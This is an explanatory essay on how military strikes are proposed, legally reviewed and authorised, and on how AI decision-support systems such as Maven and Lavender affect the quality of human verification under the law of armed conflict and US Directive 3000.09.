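# Human review of lethal decisions: legal review, command authorisation and the limits of algorithmic advice

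## How a strike is proposed, checked and authorised

Before a military force attacks a building, vehicle or person, intelligence staff must show that they have identified the target correctly. Others estimate how many civilians the strike would hurt, a military lawyer advises on whether it would be lawful, and a commander decides whether to order it. Armed forces call this process targeting. Software now does a growing share of the work, finding objects in imagery, linking them to other intelligence and recommending what to strike. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that US forces used AI more in the 2026 war with Iran than in any earlier conflict. A person still formally makes the decision, but may not notice when a recommendation is wrong.

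Two rates describe how well a reviewer performs, though neither means much alone. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct ones the reviewer rejects. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error but also stops every lawful strike. A reviewer who rejects one proposal in ten at random has a catch rate and a false rejection rate of 10% each. This reviewer is rubber-stamping, despite saying no fairly often, and is no more useful as a check than one who approves everything, because in both cases approval does not depend on whether the recommendation is right.

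The American procedure is the easiest to follow in public documents. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a Joint Chiefs of Staff manual since revised, sets out who does what between a commander's first guidance and the assessment of the damage.

### The rules an attack has to meet

Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may aim only at military objectives. Military equipment qualifies by its nature. An ordinary building qualifies only if its location, purpose or use contributes effectively to the enemy's military action, and if destroying or capturing it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a school or shop, which becomes a military objective when enemy forces take up position in it and may stop being one when they leave. Anyone checking a target therefore needs current evidence, because a building that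 was a lawful target last month may not be one today.

Under the rule of proportionality, a commander may not order an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule sets no numerical limit, and it does not make every civilian death unlawful. The rule of precautions requires planners and crews to take feasible steps to avoid civilian harm, such as verifying the target, choosing another weapon, or warning civilians when the attack does not depend on surprise. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful.

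All of this depends on accurate facts. Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, points out that a leader's certainty about a target's identity and military value almost always comes from intelligence analysis. If analysts have wrongly assessed a building, a lawyer can apply the rules correctly and still not catch the error.

### One building, from detection to impact

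In this invented example, an army is shelling a neighbouring country, whose forces follow American military practice and want to find the headquarters directing the guns. An analyst thinks a two-storey building at the edge of a town is a command post, because it has new aerials on the roof, cars arrive at odd hours and military radio traffic is coming from somewhere nearby.

The joint force commander, who leads all the services in the operation, has already issued guidance on which targets matter, what counts as identifying one, and who may validate targets on his behalf. Working within that guidance, the analyst has images, intercepts and reports, but she cannot see from them what the building is for. The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* acknowledges that analysts mostly cannot observe a target's function directly, and that a plausible conclusion about it can involve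 speculation. Calling the building a command post is such a conclusion. The analyst can drop the idea, wait for more information, or make a target nomination (a proposal that a particular person, object or place be attacked), which at this stage is only a request that colleagues develop the case. She nominates the building and opens an electronic folder for it.

A target developer records in that folder how the building fits into the enemy's command system, which part of it matters and exactly where a weapon should land. He can refuse to move it forward if there isn't enough evidence. Doctrine requires enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for an attack, which leaves much to judgement. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*, quotes a Pentagon manual's warning, printed in bold, that careless target development can in extreme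 cases have "negative strategic repercussions".

At this point the joint force commander can ask the intelligence agencies to vet the target if he sees a high risk that it has been mischaracterised, or if civilians may also be using the site. Of the outside checks, vetting comes closest to testing whether a supposed command post really is one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional because checking every target would overload the agencies, and the agencies' answer does not restrict the commander's authority to attack.

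Staff also check the building and its surroundings against the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and embassies. If the building itself is on the list, nobody can lawfully authorise a strike on it until the commander gets it removed on evidence of military use. This check works only for places that somebody has added to the list. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a missing entry is one suspected cause of the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

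The next step is validation. In the full sense of the word, this means checking against evidence that a proposed target is what its proposers claim and that forces may lawfully strike it, and refusing the target if it fails either test. The doctrinal step of that name focuses more on whether the strike is permitted. A target validation board, or a similar body, asks whether the building meets the commander's guidance and whether attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (orders that limit when and how troops may use force, often more tightly than the law does). The board can refuse the target or put it on a restricted list with conditions, such as a ban on cluster munitions. But it works from the folder and has no separate source for finding out if the folder is wrong about the aerials.

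Once the building is on a target list, planners choose a weapon and an analyst follows a set procedure to forecast the civilian harm a strike would cause. This forecast is called a collateral damage estimate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) qualify these analysts in a five-day course of about 40 hours, 12 of them practical exercises. The analysts examine what different weapons would do to the surroundings and, according to Defense Daily, recommend ways to reduce the damage. If there is a block of flats across the road from the supposed command post, using a smaller bomb or striking when the street is empty may lower the estimate.

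The estimate also determines who may approve the strike. Lawfare's *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making* (2022) reports that higher-scoring targets require stricter precautions and eventually approval from a more senior commander. The system aims to keep the risk of collateral damage below 10%, or below 1% for critical infrastructure. Targets above a command's own threshold go to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Lawfare calls the method a "humanitarian math problem", a phrase that fits the estimate better than the decision, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out deciding by numbers alone. Commands have still sometimes used a fixed cut-off for expected civilian casualties. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that without something like it, nothing forces staff to discuss how many casualties are acceptable.

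The collateral damage estimate does not test whether the building has been correctly identified. Collateral damage means harm to people and things that are not lawful targets. If the supposed headquarters is really a tax office, the estimate would tend to exclude the clerks inside because they would be classed as enemy staff, and it could therefore be misleadingly low.

The legal adviser (a judge advocate in US forces) reads the target folder, the collateral damage estimate and the rules of engagement, and tells the commander whether the strike would be lawful. She can object, ask for more evidence or suggest conditions. She does not usually authorise strikes and has no formal power to forbid them.

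That power lies with the commander who holds engagement authority, the power of a named level of command to order a particular kind of strike. He can approve, refuse or change a proposed strike. He may also spare a lawful target because his side learns more by listening to it than by destroying it. In deliberate planning, he rules on a draft list of prioritised targets, in which the building is one line. Staff have condensed the "extensive, detailed" folders into short briefs, so he has to ask if he wants to know why anyone thinks the building is a headquarters.

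Former officials told Albergotti that in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, reviewers look at each planned target again and can send any that seems odd for a closer comparison of old and new satellite images. The crew makes the last check. They must positively identify the target from what they and their sensors observe, and they keep checking until they release the weapon. They can hold fire because children have walked into the yard, but they are much less likely to discover that the building was never a command post, since an office with aerials on its roof looks the same from the air whether or not it is one.

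### When there is less time

The building in the example has stood there for weeks, so the staff use deliberate targeting, in which they plan strikes in advance from a list. Lawfare puts the lead time at up to ten days and normally at least 24 hours. If the headquarters moved and a drone found its officers in a farmhouse they might leave within the hour, going after them would be dynamic targeting, the procedure for targets that emerge during operations, too late to be included in the plan. The distinction is about time, and the U.S. Air Force calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones.

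For the farmhouse, the staff go through six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A sensor picks up a possible target, other sensors confirm what and where it is, and somebody keeps it in view. In the "target" step, staff validate the target, check it against restrictions such as the no-strike list, estimate the damage a strike would do and obtain approval. They may run parts of this step in parallel with the earlier ones to save time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same rigour as in a planned strike but accept that the target file may hold less detail. They allow for a "much abbreviated" approval process where one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon.

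Lawfare notes that lawyers cannot always take part in a particular dynamic strike, though they have a say in the general procedure for approving such strikes. The outside vetting and the second review a day or two before the strike would presumably be the first checks to be dropped. Strikes in self-defence, when troops under threat call for help, fall outside the joint process. Lawfare adds that US forces fighting the Islamic State sometimes claimed self-defence when the threat to them was less clear.

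### Where the software comes in

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and recommends or ranks targets or actions, while a person formally decides. Such a system could have been used on the invented building at several points before anyone opened a folder on it. Detection software scans satellite and drone images and marks the aerials and the cars. Fusion software links the radio traffic, and perhaps the phones of people going in and out, to the address. Other software ranks the building against several hundred others, and a planning tool proposes an aircraft and a bomb.

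Some of these functions are easier to check than others. A reviewer can look at an image and see that an object labelled as an aerial is a washing line. When data is fused, the reviewer sees one dot on a map instead of six reports, and has to go back to the reports to learn that two of them concerned the house next door. Ranking determines which targets people examine at all.

Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional strike in which software gives a man a score of seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy army, the level at which it classes people as members. An analyst has three minutes to review the posts, contacts and movements behind the score. He reads some of the material, skips the rest and confirms. Because the story is fictional, it isn't evidence of how often analysts do this, but it illustrates two difficulties with the check. The analyst reads the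 man's posts in machine translation, and the system that produced the score also selected the evidence for checking it.

Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US combatant command uses the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built. The software marks possible targets on a digital map and moves them into a queue for commanders. Staff used to move such detections by hand across eight or nine separate systems, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said in a video that Lyngaas describes. Albergotti reports that Maven can also suggest targets and help to rank them and choose munitions, and that language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it. A defence official quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026) said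 that the military might also have generative AI rank target lists, with people vetting the result. For now, Albergotti reports, AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets rather than with fixed sites that analysts listed long ago. If so, people have the least time to check the targets that AI helps with most.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, report that a US Army corps using Maven did with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. The comparison doesn't show how many of the other 1,980 had transferred data between screens and how many had questioned it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits the system with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, though each review could take longer because teams work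 in parallel and staff can prepare planned targets long in advance. Giving each of 1,000 targets one hour of one person's attention in a day would still take 125 people working eight-hour shifts.

An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further approval once someone has activated it. A human is said to be "in the loop" when they must approve each action, and "on the loop" when they watch and can intervene. US officials say Maven is used with a human in the loop, and on that basis Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions".

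In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan (2026) reports from conversations with the company that users can automate parts of its software to the point where a person approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. A human is still in the loop, but that approval may be the last human action, with no crew left to hold fire.

Official policy does not specify how much human involvement is enough. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but, as Lyngaas notes, leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. The Cove, an Australian Army website, presents the directive's wording alongside British and NATO wordings that also use "appropriate".

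### Four reviews that go by one name

When officials say that people reviewed a strike, they can mean very different things. One kind of review takes place before a force fields a new weapon, when lawyers examine whether troops can ever use that type of weapon lawfully. Their conclusion applies to every later use, but the review does not assess whether a particular target, such as the building at the edge of the town, can lawfully be attacked.

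Target reviewers decide whether, for example, a building is a command post and whether forces may attack it. Those who review the strike's legality accept that answer and decide whether the commander may hit the building with the chosen bomb at the planned hour, given the flats across the road. A careful proportionality judgement can therefore rest on a mistaken identification without revealing the mistake.

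After a strike, staff determine whether the weapon hit, whether the target has stopped functioning, what else the strike damaged and whether to attack again. An assessor can confirm from imagery that a building has collapsed without checking what the building was used for. A 2022 Lawfare article proposed that the Pentagon add audits after strikes, mainly to deter units from bypassing the targeting process.

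## What the law asks of legal advisers and commanders

Most of the duties behind these checks come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 places the duty to check a target on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". For the supposed command post, that means the commander and the staff who plan the strike. They must do "everything feasible" to verify that the building is a military objective. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one whose attack endangers civilians least. Article 57 does not specify who must cancel an attack on an unlawful target, so that duty plausibly applies to anyone who can still stop the strike, including the crew.

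Article 82 requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders "when necessary". Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Articles 50(1) and 52(3) set out what an attacker must presume in case of doubt.

### States outside the treaty

According to the Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the protocol by June 2025. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, so the treaty itself bound neither side in their 2026 war. Israel has not signed it. All three must still follow customary law, the rules that bind every state because states generally observe them and accept them as law.

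Wolf (2025) writes in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that the duty to verify is probably one of those rules, in civil wars as well as wars between states. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law also listed a duty to provide legal advisers, but no separate duty to review weapons. The US government has disputed that study's methods, but it reviews new weapons and assigns lawyers to commands under its own regulations. It could change those regulations without breaking the protocol.

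Israel's Supreme Court applied customary law to the army in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings. The court held that before attacking a civilian for taking part in hostilities, the army needs thoroughly verified information about who the person is and what they have been doing, and must check carefully if there is doubt.

### What to presume when in doubt

Under Article 50(1), a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. The rule for objects is narrower because it covers only those normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt about their use, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action.

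Read literally, the rule on persons would prohibit almost every attack, since intelligence rarely removes all doubt. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the rule applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the information reasonably available to him.

The United States went further, and in the Pentagon's 2015 Law of War Manual it denied that customary law contained any such presumption (Lieber Institute, *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, 2023). The Pentagon's lawyers feared that a presumption would put civilians in more danger and undermine respect for the law, presumably because it would reward fighters who pose as civilians.

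The US Department of Defense reversed its position in July 2023, when it updated its Law of War Manual. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives, according to the new wording quoted in a Lieber Institute commentary. The department's announcement, *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, describes a new section on verifying targets and says commanders may still act "at the speed of relevance" on a good-faith assessment of what they know.

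The revision doesn't specify how much information is enough. A former military legal adviser, writing for the Lieber Institute, objected that a lawyer would now have to tell a commander to presume civilian status without being able to say what degree of certainty overcomes the presumption. He added that every practitioner he had spoken to disliked the change. *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual* (Voss, 2023) found that the change in legal interpretation was significant but that there was confusion about how to implement it.

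The gap matters for software because "indicates" sets a low standard. A score of 70 out of 100 arguably indicates that a man is a fighter, but it also leaves doubt about whether he is. An American commander could cite the score as the information that overcomes the presumption, while a lawyer applying Article 50(1) could cite it as the reason to treat him as a civilian.

### The reasonable commander

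A commander can attack the wrong building without breaking the law. The legal test is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time.

Lawyers usually trace this standard to the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who retreated through northern Norway in late 1944. He expected Soviet troops to pursue him, so he ordered his men to destroy houses and other property across Finnmark to deny the Soviets shelter and supplies. They never pursued him, and in 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg found that military necessity had not required the destruction. It still acquitted him on that charge because, given the situation as it appeared to him, he could honestly have concluded that the destruction was necessary. It convicted him of other crimes, including the killing of hostages.

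Later tribunals required more than honest belief, which alone would be a very lenient test. In the Galić case (2003), judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia assessed expected civilian casualties from the position of a reasonably well-informed person making reasonable use of the available information. A committee advising that tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, quoted by Wolf, wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets, and must direct his forces to use the technical means they have to identify targets properly. A commander who made no arrangements to find out what a building was used for would therefore struggle to plead ignorance.

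States have also tried to prevent commanders from being judged in hindsight. When Algeria joined the protocol, it declared that whether a precaution is "feasible" depends on the information and means available at the time, according to a text reproduced by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.

### When the information is a score

If the folder at the command post contains a score of 92 out of 100 and no reasons, the commander can ask his staff about the score, but they may know no more than he does. Rendulic could at least question the officers who brought him reports of Soviet movements.

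Relying on the score may still be reasonable. Commanders have long acted on reports from agents whose names they never learn and on intercepts in languages they can't read. They can reasonably do so when someone they trust knows how often the source has been right. A high score doesn't by itself show that a building is likely to be a command post, so the commander would need to know how often buildings rated 92 have turned out to be command posts in this war and against this enemy.

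A commander can misread even a measured error rate. In a population of a million adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters, software that flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of the civilians would produce a list of 27,000 fighters and 9,700 civilians. Roughly one name in four would be wrong. The supplier could truthfully advertise a 1% error rate, and the commander could easily take this to mean that 99% of the people on the list are fighters.

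Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output behind it. Lyngaas adds that the commander, or his advisers, must know where the intelligence came from. A Pentagon official said that the human operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for lawful use. That statement does not cover what they must know before they approve a strike.

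If judges looked only at the information that reached the commander, he would have an incentive to use a system that passed on fewer facts, because his decision would be easier to defend if he had fewer warning signs to ignore. The committee reduces this problem by insisting on an effective intelligence system, which makes the commander answerable for how information reaches him. Whether anyone faces punishment for a wrongful strike is a separate question of criminal law.

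### Whether a recommendation can count as verification

Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage where a mistake could lead to an attack on a civilian. Many of those stages come before any reviewer sees a name. He illustrates this with press reports about Lavender, a system that Israel's army reportedly used in Gaza to rate residents from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. The facts are disputed, and Wolf doesn't assume the reports are true.

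To use such a system, officials first decide which class of people they may lawfully attack, such as members of an armed group. They or their engineers then select the features the software will use to identify those people. Some features make a person a target, such as carrying ammunition for the group, while others are proxies that targets tend to share. Armies used proxies long before they had software. A soldier's uniform, for example, is evidence that he belongs to the enemy's forces, and it is this membership that makes him a lawful target. Frequent changes of phone are much weaker evidence, so the software combines many such signs into a score.

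Somebody must also choose the score at which a person becomes a target. In one of Wolf's hypothetical examples, 99% of the people who match every feature are fighters, but only half of all fighters match every feature. If the commander lowers the threshold to 90% of the features, he adds more fighters to the list, but also more civilians.

Forces then have to locate the listed person and confirm that the man in the house is him. If they get this wrong, a correct judgement about the intended target does not protect the person they strike. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for another building. If 90% of the names on a list are correct, forces find the right person 90% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent, about 81 strikes in 100 hit a correctly listed person.

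How much an army must do about these errors depends on what counts as "feasible". Wolf reads the word as letting commanders weigh the benefit to civilians against military disadvantages such as delay, extra staff and missed targets. This weighing cannot excuse deliberately attacking civilians. In every 200 nominations, halving the errors removes 20 wrong names if the error rate is 20%, but only one if the rate is 1%. An army might have to accept a delay for the larger gain but not for the smaller one.

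An army must establish the error rate before it can make that comparison, and Wolf treats doing so as a precaution in its own right. (He uses "rate of false positives" for both the share of civilians who are flagged and the share of flagged people who are civilians. The example of a million adults shows that these can be far apart.) The error rate will often be hard to measure, because somebody has to find out who the people on earlier lists really were, and after an air strike much of the evidence may be under rubble.

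Wolf describes two ways for a reviewer to catch the software's errors. The first is a plausibility test, in which the reviewer looks at some of the data the system used and judges whether the result looks right. The chance of catching an error this way depends on the reviewer's time, training and working hours, and on whether the reviewer can understand the system. The second is to check something the software has not yet used. The reported check on Lavender's output was of this second kind. The reviewer confirmed that the proposed target was a man, because the armed groups had no known female operatives. This check can catch a woman flagged by mistake, but not a male civilian. If 95 of every 100 wrongly flagged people were men, a reviewer who made no mistakes would still catch only the five women.

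Israel has argued that critics should consider the whole targeting process, in which it says staff verify targets as they would without the software. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt has observed that an analyst could do the software's task by hand, though usually more slowly and less comprehensively. If staff examine each target on independent evidence, it makes little legal difference whether software or an analyst nominated it. Israel's argument therefore depends on whether staff still do this when the software gives them many more targets to check.

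Wolf cites Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey, who published their criticism in 2024, among the scholars who focus on the human operator. These scholars worry that reviewers have too little time, know too little about the system and trust it too readily. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. If the critics are right about how reviewers behave, a reviewer's approval adds little to the software's recommendation, and an army that treats the approval as verification is counting the software's judgement twice.

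Wolf accepts that automation bias is a risk but thinks armies can reduce it through selection, training and working conditions. His argument is weaker on how to balance targeting errors. He asks what probability is enough to treat someone as a target but gives no figure, leaving the commander to weigh civilians wrongly listed against fighters missed. A commander under pressure to produce targets may give too much weight to the fighters missed. The presumption of civilian status should limit that weight, though neither the treaty nor the American manual sets a figure.

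A recommendation can therefore form part of verification, but it is probably not enough when a further check is quick and available. "Everything feasible" is a standard for effort as well as accuracy. If an analyst could compare the command post with a current image in five minutes, and the delay would do little harm to the operation, a score of 92 does not justify skipping the comparison.

### Does the software need a weapons review?

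Article 36 covers a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". A program that ranks buildings does no damage itself, and a person decides what to do with its list. On a narrow reading, it belongs with maps, radios and databases, which armies don't normally review as weapons. On a broader reading, software that determines whom an army considers attacking is part of how the army fights, and so part of its methods. Wolf uses "method of warfare" for the combination of software that classifies targets and the people who check its output. He adds that if the combination produces an extremely high rate of errors, its use may amount to an indiscriminate attack.

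The broader reading fits the purpose of the article better. A state reviews a weapon before using it because some weapons can't be aimed well enough to distinguish soldiers from civilians. An accurate bomb will also hit civilians if the target list is full of them, so it would be odd to test the bomb's guidance and ignore the process that supplies its coordinates. But reviewers would need a limit, since even a payroll database can supply a target's address. The review might sensibly extend only to software that nominates or ranks specific targets.

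A legal review would also have to cover the people who check the software's output, as well as the software itself. The same program is much more dangerous with someone who approves everything than with someone who catches half of its errors. Commanders can also change how the system behaves after the review. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 changes who is put on the list without any change to the code, and moving the system to another country may make its features useless. Article 36 doesn't specify when such changes require a new review, and it doesn't require states to publish the results.

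Even under the narrow reading, planners must examine the error rate under Article 57 if Wolf is right that the duty to verify covers the choice of software, features and threshold. They would lose only the earlier timing of a weapons review, which comes before the system enters service, when a state can still refuse to buy it.

### How the legal adviser works

Lawyers had almost no part in choosing targets during the Second World War. According to Lawfare, American judge advocates joined routine targeting only in the early 1990s, when precision weapons made it practical for commanders to consider nearly every bomb. Article 82 doesn't require a lawyer for each strike. A commander may go ahead with a strike against his legal adviser's advice, but he then has to explain why he thought it was lawful.

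The adviser has a chance of noticing a mistaken identification only if she can ask for the reports behind the target folder and has enough time to read them. With a scored target, she also has to know which features the software used, how often it has been wrong in similar conditions and what anyone has checked since. She is unlikely to get those answers in the minutes before a dynamic strike. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told Lyngaas that the need for legal experts will grow at every stage from buying a weapon to firing it. The choice of threshold, for example, determines in advance how much doubt the force will tolerate, and a lawyer who first encounters the system during a strike is too late to advise on that choice.

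A legal adviser also works for the commander she may have to contradict. To protect her independence, American law forbids Defense Department officials to interfere with the legal advice judge advocates give commanders. A senior judge advocate heads each service's lawyers, and the Air Force alone has about 1,300 judge advocates on active duty, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?*. An adviser who meets resistance can take a question to a more senior lawyer. But Maurer (2025), in *JAGs Alone Can't Defend Rule of Law*, argues that institutional obstacles prevent lawyers in tactical units from serving as a safeguard against misuse of the military.

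### The American corps since 2025

In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, Lieutenant Generals Joseph Berger and Charles Plummer. Some outlets, including Law & Crime (2025), reported three dismissals, but according to Military.com's *'People Are Very Scared'* (2025), the Navy's top lawyer had already resigned in late 2024, and Rear Admiral Lia Reynolds, who was doing the job, stayed.

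Hegseth told Fox News that he wanted lawyers who give "sound constitutional advice" and don't try to be "roadblocks to anything that happens". He also said he wasn't certain the officers were "well-suited" to the job, according to Firstpost's *US Defence Secretary fires top military lawyers, says not 'well-suited' for duty* (2025). CNN, in a report carried by ABC 17 News, said that a right-wing social media account had accused Berger of defying Hegseth's policies against diversity programmes a week before his dismissal, and that the Army denied the accusation.

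Former senior Air Force lawyers disagreed about what the dismissals meant. Thomas Ayres said on social media that Hegseth was entitled to seek new nominees. Steven Lepper took the remark about roadblocks to imply that legal oversight was expendable. The dismissals and Hegseth's remarks may have made advisers more reluctant to object, but they did not change the duty to verify or the lawyer's formal role.

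In March 2026, shortly after the war with Iran began, Hegseth ordered what he called a "ruthless" review of the services' legal offices. He argued that the offices had become bloated and duplicative and had drawn lawyers away from advising commanders in the field, according to TAG24's *Hegseth calls for "ruthless" review of US military's legal offices*. The Czech site natoaktual.cz reports that the review covers operational law and whether civilians should take over some uniformed lawyers' roles.

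In May Hegseth set up a panel under the Pentagon's general counsel, Earl Matthews, to review the whole military legal system. He had disbanded an independent panel on military justice the year before. Unlike the old panel, which reported to Congress, the new one reports to him, according to Military Times' *Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system* (2026). Hegseth said commanders needed reliable advice to "lead decisively". Ira Rushing, a National Guard judge advocate, agreed that parts of the system need reform and pointed to long delays in correcting military records. Lepper replied that Hegseth had offered no evidence that lawyers slow down battlefield decisions. Figures on how often lawyers object to strikes, and how often commanders overrule them, would help to settle that dispute, but the US military doesn't routinely publish them.

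The administration's use of military lawyers fits poorly with Hegseth's wish to return them to commanders. It has assigned many of them to civilian work as immigration judges and special prosecutors, roughly 600 according to *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges* (Ioanes, 2026). In June 2026, Republican lawmakers removed a provision that would have limited such assignments, according to *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs in civilian roles* (Novelly, 2026). On 4 November the Pentagon was still calling a review of the military legal system "forthcoming", according to the headline reproduced in *Pentagon Official Discusses Forthcoming Review of Military Legal System* (Semblen, 2026).

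## The view that an accountable commander's decision is enough

Many defence officials think a strike has had enough human review once a named commander, with a lawyer available, has decided to order it. On this view, it matters little whether an analyst or a program first proposed the target.

Hegseth told senators that "we follow the law and humans make decisions", according to Lyngaas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June 2026 that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". In April 2024, Israel's military responded similarly to press reports about Lavender. It told the Guardian that it had no AI system for identifying militants, that its information systems were tools for analysts, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

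The Israeli statement goes further than the American ones because it refers to an independent examination, which checks the evidence behind a decision if analysts really carry it out. A commander can be in charge of a decision without anyone having checked that evidence.

### The case for it

The law of armed conflict regulates what people may attack and how much care they must take, but mostly leaves them free to choose how they find targets. Lyngaas found that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on where they may use AI in making them. Supporters can count the lack of an explicit limit as a strength, since a rule written for one kind of software may not fit later kinds.

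Gary Corn, the former Joint Chiefs lawyer, applies the ordinary test of reasonableness to AI. "The AI is only as good as the data it can draw on," he told Lyngaas, adding that the same is true of people. Michael Schmitt similarly observed that an analyst could do the software's task by hand. Neither remark implies that current practice is careful enough. Corn compared the Pentagon's approach to sprinting with scissors, and said that anyone who uses an autonomous system needs confidence that it will stay within the law.

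The second argument is that a commander who bears the whole responsibility for a strike has a personal interest in how his staff reached their recommendation. If officers could blame the software for a bad strike, everyone in the process would have an excuse and little reason to ask questions. The Pentagon's current targeting manual, which Bloomberg has seen, makes commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of strikes in their area, whatever automated tools they use.

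Supporters also point out that people make mistakes without software, as NATO's planners did in Belgrade in 1999, so the fair comparison is between staff who use the software and staff who don't. A program that compares a satellite image with last year's might catch a new playground that an analyst misses in the last hour of a night shift. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg they hoped for automated checks like this, with software comparing a target against public sources such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. This is probably the most promising version of the argument, because the software is used to find reasons not to strike.

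The last argument is that better and faster information spares civilians. General Michael "Erik" Kurilla, who oversaw the US bombing of Iran in 2025, said that AI combines hundreds of thousands of data points and gives commanders "decision advantage". If staff learn in time that a street has filled with people, they can delay the attack. But Kurilla also said that his command had built a system able to strike more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours, and a lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer errors at that volume. If unaided staff carry out 100 strikes and get 10% wrong, while staff with software carry out 1,000 and get 5% wrong, the number of wrong strikes rises from 10 to 50. Supporters could answer that the extra strikes shorten the war, but that claim about strategy would need its own evidence.

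### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the Pentagon's main written policy on human judgement and weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, whose office handled the 2023 update, called it "not a major policy change" and said it did not prohibit any particular weapon.

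The directive requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". It does not define that phrase, but some of its other requirements make it more specific. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or prompt the operator for instructions. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgement.

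These are mostly requirements for equipment and training. A weapon can meet all of them and still have an operator who approves everything. The directive also requires the people who authorise or operate weapons to act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, but it sets no minimum time for examining a target and no minimum rate for catching errors.

Campaigners and many governments want to require "meaningful human control". The US government explained why it chose differently in a 2018 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. One reason was that the right amount of human involvement varies with the weapon and the situation. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop incoming missiles, while the staff in the command-post example had weeks.

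The other reason was that controlling a weapon differs from exercising judgement about force. A soldier who launches a homing missile can't steer it afterwards, but may have thought hard about whether to launch it. An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each strike a system recommends controls the weapon but, as the paper acknowledged, exercises little if any judgement. The American argument for the word "judgment" therefore counts against the view that approval alone is enough.

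Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the update missed a chance to clear up ambiguity left over from 2012. The objection is fair even if flexibility is sensible, because a standard that varies with circumstances still needs a way to tell when people have failed to meet it.

The phrase also doesn't require a person to approve every attack. The directive sets out how developers can get approval for autonomous weapons, which by definition need no operator's consent to each attack. A Pentagon official nonetheless told Lyngaas that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop".

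### The reviews it imposes

Most autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before entering service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree at the first stage, and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. These officials check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Later substantial changes to the algorithms, mission, operating environment or intended targets require new approvals.

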